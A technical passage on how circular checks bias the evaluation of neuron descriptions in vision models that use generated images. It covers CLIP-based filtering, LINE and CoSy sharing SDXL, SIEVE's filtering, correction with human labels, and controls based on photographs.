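The form of the request may also affect the answer. Dai and colleagues used Qwen3-VL to check whether images still matched their original prompts after attempts to make them less stereotyped. Their request quotes the prompt first and asks for "true" or "false" before the explanation, so the model gives its verdict before describing anything. A more cautious tester could ask what kind of facial hair the person has, without mentioning the description, and then compare the answer with the description.

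### When the unit is part of the checker

CLIP is often used to check generated images, and it is also a common subject of interpretability research. Suppose a CLIP unit responds to water but is labeled "boat", and half of the generated boat pictures contain water. With the usual illustrative figures, the label's AUC is 0.73. The unit's activation contributes to CLIP's encoding of each image, so CLIPScore may be higher for the pictures with water. If the CLIPScore filter passes 90% of the boats on water and 50% of the boats on land, water appears in 64% of the passed images and the AUC rises to 0.80. Every picture showed a boat, so the filter corrected no image errors and raised the AUC by removing mostly boats on land, which were evidence against the label.

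The formula that corrects a score using the failed images doesn't help here, because it assumes the checker's verdict is unrelated to the unit's response. The tester needs a checker that doesn't use the network under study. For CLIP, that also excludes multimodal models such as LLaVA-1.5, which process images with CLIP's image encoder.

### LINE and its benchmark use the same generator

A method that searches for descriptions and the benchmark that scores them can also share errors. LINE looks for the phrase whose SDXL pictures activate a unit most, and CoSy then tests that phrase on new SDXL pictures. The new pictures remove the effect of chance, but SDXL's systematic errors remain. If SDXL usually drew straw around a hen, LINE could label a straw unit "hen" and CoSy could give that label a high score.

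LINE's search starts with the five ImageNet class names whose photographs activate the unit most and five random class names. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then proposes phrases over ten rounds, and a final step adds a phrase that summarises the best three. On average, the language model proposed the highest-scoring phrase for 25% of units.

LINE's AUC fell slightly when Zaigrajew and colleagues replaced SDXL with FLUX.1-dev in the search but kept SDXL in the benchmark. The table adds their other scores, averaged over the same six combinations of network and training data. The third row uses the best of the ten starting names, without a search. The last row gives the best result on each score among three other methods.

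| Labels | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE with SDXL | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with FLUX.1-dev | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| Starting names only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| Best other method | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.041 |

The correlation with SigLIP's scores for photographs, which involves no generated images, hardly differs between the two searches. This suggests that the searches find equally good labels and that the mismatch between generators lowers the AUC and MAD. The shared generator therefore gives LINE an advantage equal to about a fifth of its lead over the other methods in AUC and just under a third of its lead in MAD. After the switch, LINE lost first place only on a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of places, where its MAD was 3.51 and CLIP-Dissect's was 3.63. Running CoSy with FLUX.1-dev as well would complete the comparison. If the mismatch is the cause, the labels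 from the FLUX search should then score higher than those from the other search.

The correlations also cast some doubt on what the search achieves. The search raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95, but it raised the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047, and the correlation fell in three of the six combinations. Zaigrajew and colleagues explain that their search maximises a quantity closely aligned with AUC and MAD, and that these two measures are only weakly related to the correlation. Labels that became narrower during the search would also produce this pattern.

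The ranking of other methods also depends on which score is used. Describe-and-Dissect, which builds its labels from captions of image crops, trailed LINE by 0.19 in AUC but by only 0.006 in correlation. Its correlation was higher than LINE's for both networks trained on photographs of places.

### SIEVE filters and grades with one score

SIEVE uses the activation rate both to discard descriptions and to grade those that remain. Discarding low values raises the average even when the values differ only by chance. Suppose every description had a true rate of 0.73 and the tester made 50 images for each. The measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, and keeping only those above the mean would raise the average to 0.78.

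In Ji and colleagues' ResNet-50 results, the filter raised SIEVE's mean rate from 72.87% to 86.29%. CLIP-Dissect, which has no such filter, had a mean rate of 57.91%. Nearly half of SIEVE's 28-point lead therefore comes from filtering by the same score used to measure the lead.

The filter seems to remove some wrong descriptions. For output units, Ji and colleagues compared the descriptions with the true class names using MPNet, a text model that SIEVE doesn't use to choose descriptions. Verification raised the average similarity from 0.419 to 0.455. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.446 with the same vocabulary, so SIEVE's lead on this more independent measure is slight. A fairer test for hidden units would use new images generated from the surviving descriptions, preferably with a different generator.

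### Correcting the checker with human labels

Circularity is a matter of degree, and a partly correlated check is better than none. In the opening example, even the checker with shared expectations raised the share of correct images from 60% to 69%, and 73% of the images it rejected were wrong. But the tester needs evidence from outside the two models to tell whether the share of correct images is 69% or 87%.

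One source is a person who labels a random sample of the images. The tester can then correct the checker's pass rate on the full set:

q = pass rate on all images + (share correct in sample − pass rate in sample)

Suppose the checker passes 78% of 5,000 images. In a random sample of 200, a person judges 61% correct and the checker passes 79%. The estimated share of correct images in the full set is then 78% + (61% − 79%) = 60%. This correction works whatever causes the checker's errors, because a random sample contains shared errors in about the same proportion as the full set.

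The correction can change the verdict on a description. In the running example, the AUC is 0.78 on the unfiltered images. With q = 0.60, the mixture formula gives an AUC of 0.98 for correct images. With the mistaken estimate of q = 0.83, it gives 0.84, and the true description again scores below its rival.

The tester can also use the sample to measure how much a checker improves the estimate of q. With 200 human labels and no checker, the standard error of q is about 0.035. Adding the checker with independent errors reduces it to about 0.026. Adding the checker with shared expectations increases it slightly, to about 0.037, so with this formula the tester would do better to use the human labels alone.

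The sample has to be random because a checker is often confident about errors it shares with the generator. Looking only at images the checker marks as uncertain saves time but misses these errors. For a single disputed description, a person can look at all 50 images.

### Second models and positive controls

A second generator helps most if it comes from a different family. Bohacek and colleagues found that two versions of Stable Diffusion shared far more of their gaps than unrelated generators did.

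A second checker helps less the more its mistakes overlap with the first's. If two checkers each pass 90% of correct images and 20% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, then 97% of the images that pass both are correct. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 87%, as with one checker. Human labels can show which case is closer, because both checkers would pass 4% of the wrong images if their errors were independent and 20% if they were identical.

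Units of known behaviour can serve as positive controls because they should respond if the images show the intended concept. Before rejecting the description "submarine" for a hidden unit, the tester can run the same pictures through a classifier and record its "submarine" output. If that output stays low, the pictures are probably at fault. For a concept that no output unit covers, the tester can train a simple classifier on photographs of it and use that as the control. But the control is also a model and can make mistakes. One that recognises boats mainly by the water will give a high "boat" output for a picture of an empty lake.

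### Tests with photographs also rely on a model

Scoring a description on photographs avoids text-to-image errors and allows better metrics. Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 metrics through two sanity checks, one that deleted labels and one that added them. A metric passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of neurons in both checks. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation dropped for over 99% of neurons in each check.

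They also scored many descriptions of units whose function they knew. On a scale where 1 means every correct pair of unit and description outscored every incorrect one, correlation averaged 0.88, AUC as CoSy computes it averaged 0.76, and MAD averaged 0.70.

A test with generated images labels every control photograph as a negative, even one that contains the concept. Correlation penalises missing labels, so switching to it would lower the scores of true descriptions. AUC and MAD tolerate missing labels, which suits this kind of test, but for the same reason they fail to penalise descriptions that are too narrow.

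Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with generated images and recall with photographs, then combining the two in an F1 score. Precision is the share of images of the concept that activate the unit, and recall is the share of strongly activating photographs that show the concept. For a unit that responds to all pets, "dog" has a precision of 1. If dogs appear in only two thirds of the strongly activating photographs, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 score is 0.80, compared with 1 for "pet". A person can label the photographs for recall, because only those that activate the unit strongly need labels.

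Correlation needs a label for every photograph, and LINE's evaluation gets those labels from SigLIP. Oikarinen and colleagues ran their sanity checks with known labels, so those checks don't show how SigLIP's mistakes affect correlation. SigLIP learned from captioned web images, as CLIP did. It may rate a photograph of an empty lake as a fairly good match for "boat", which would raise the score of "boat" as a description of a unit that responds to water. SigLIP's errors don't depend on SDXL's images, but both models may have learned the same associations from captions.

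Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, instead used captions to test features of sparse autoencoders. LLaVA-1.5 captions 16 regions of each photograph without any information about the feature being tested. The language model Gemma uses the captions and activations for five images to guess the concept, then predicts the activations for ten more images from their captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

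As a control, the team shuffled the captions. The mean score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions contain information about what the units respond to. Shuffling wouldn't expose a captioner that mentions water whenever it sees a boat, because that habit depends on the image. As a second control, the team had 16 people perform the task for two units, "branches" and "water". Across 14 images, the people's scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.62, but with so few images the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may come from the captioner or the language model rather than from the unit.

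### Telling a bad drawing from a bad description

The two main explanations for a low score on generated images are that the description is wrong and that the images don't show the concept. The tester can usually tell these apart by having a person judge the images and by measuring the unit's response to real photographs of the concept.

| Score on generated images | Person's judgement of them | Score on photographs | Likely explanation |
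|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Mostly wrong | High | Bad drawings |
| Low | Mostly correct | Low | Bad description |
| Low | Mostly wrong | Low | Bad description, and bad drawings as well |
| Low | Mostly correct | High | The unit needs context or variety that only the photographs have |
| High | Mostly correct | Low | Added context or a narrow default in the generated images |
| High | Mostly wrong | Low | The unit responds to something in the failed drawings |
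| High | Mostly correct | High | Good description, unless both sets share the same context |

For neuron 162, the tester would collect photographs of small round beards. If far more than 26% of them passed the threshold, errors in the generated images probably caused the low score. If about a quarter passed, and a person judged that most of the generated images did show small round beards, Ji and colleagues would be right to doubt the description.

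When suitable photographs are hard to find, a second image generator can help show whether bad pictures caused a low score. The unit and the description stay the same, so if the score rises a lot, something in the first pictures probably lowered it. If a person confirms that the new pictures show the beards better, bad drawing is the likely cause. A score that stays low is weaker evidence against the description, because both generators may have failed in the same way.
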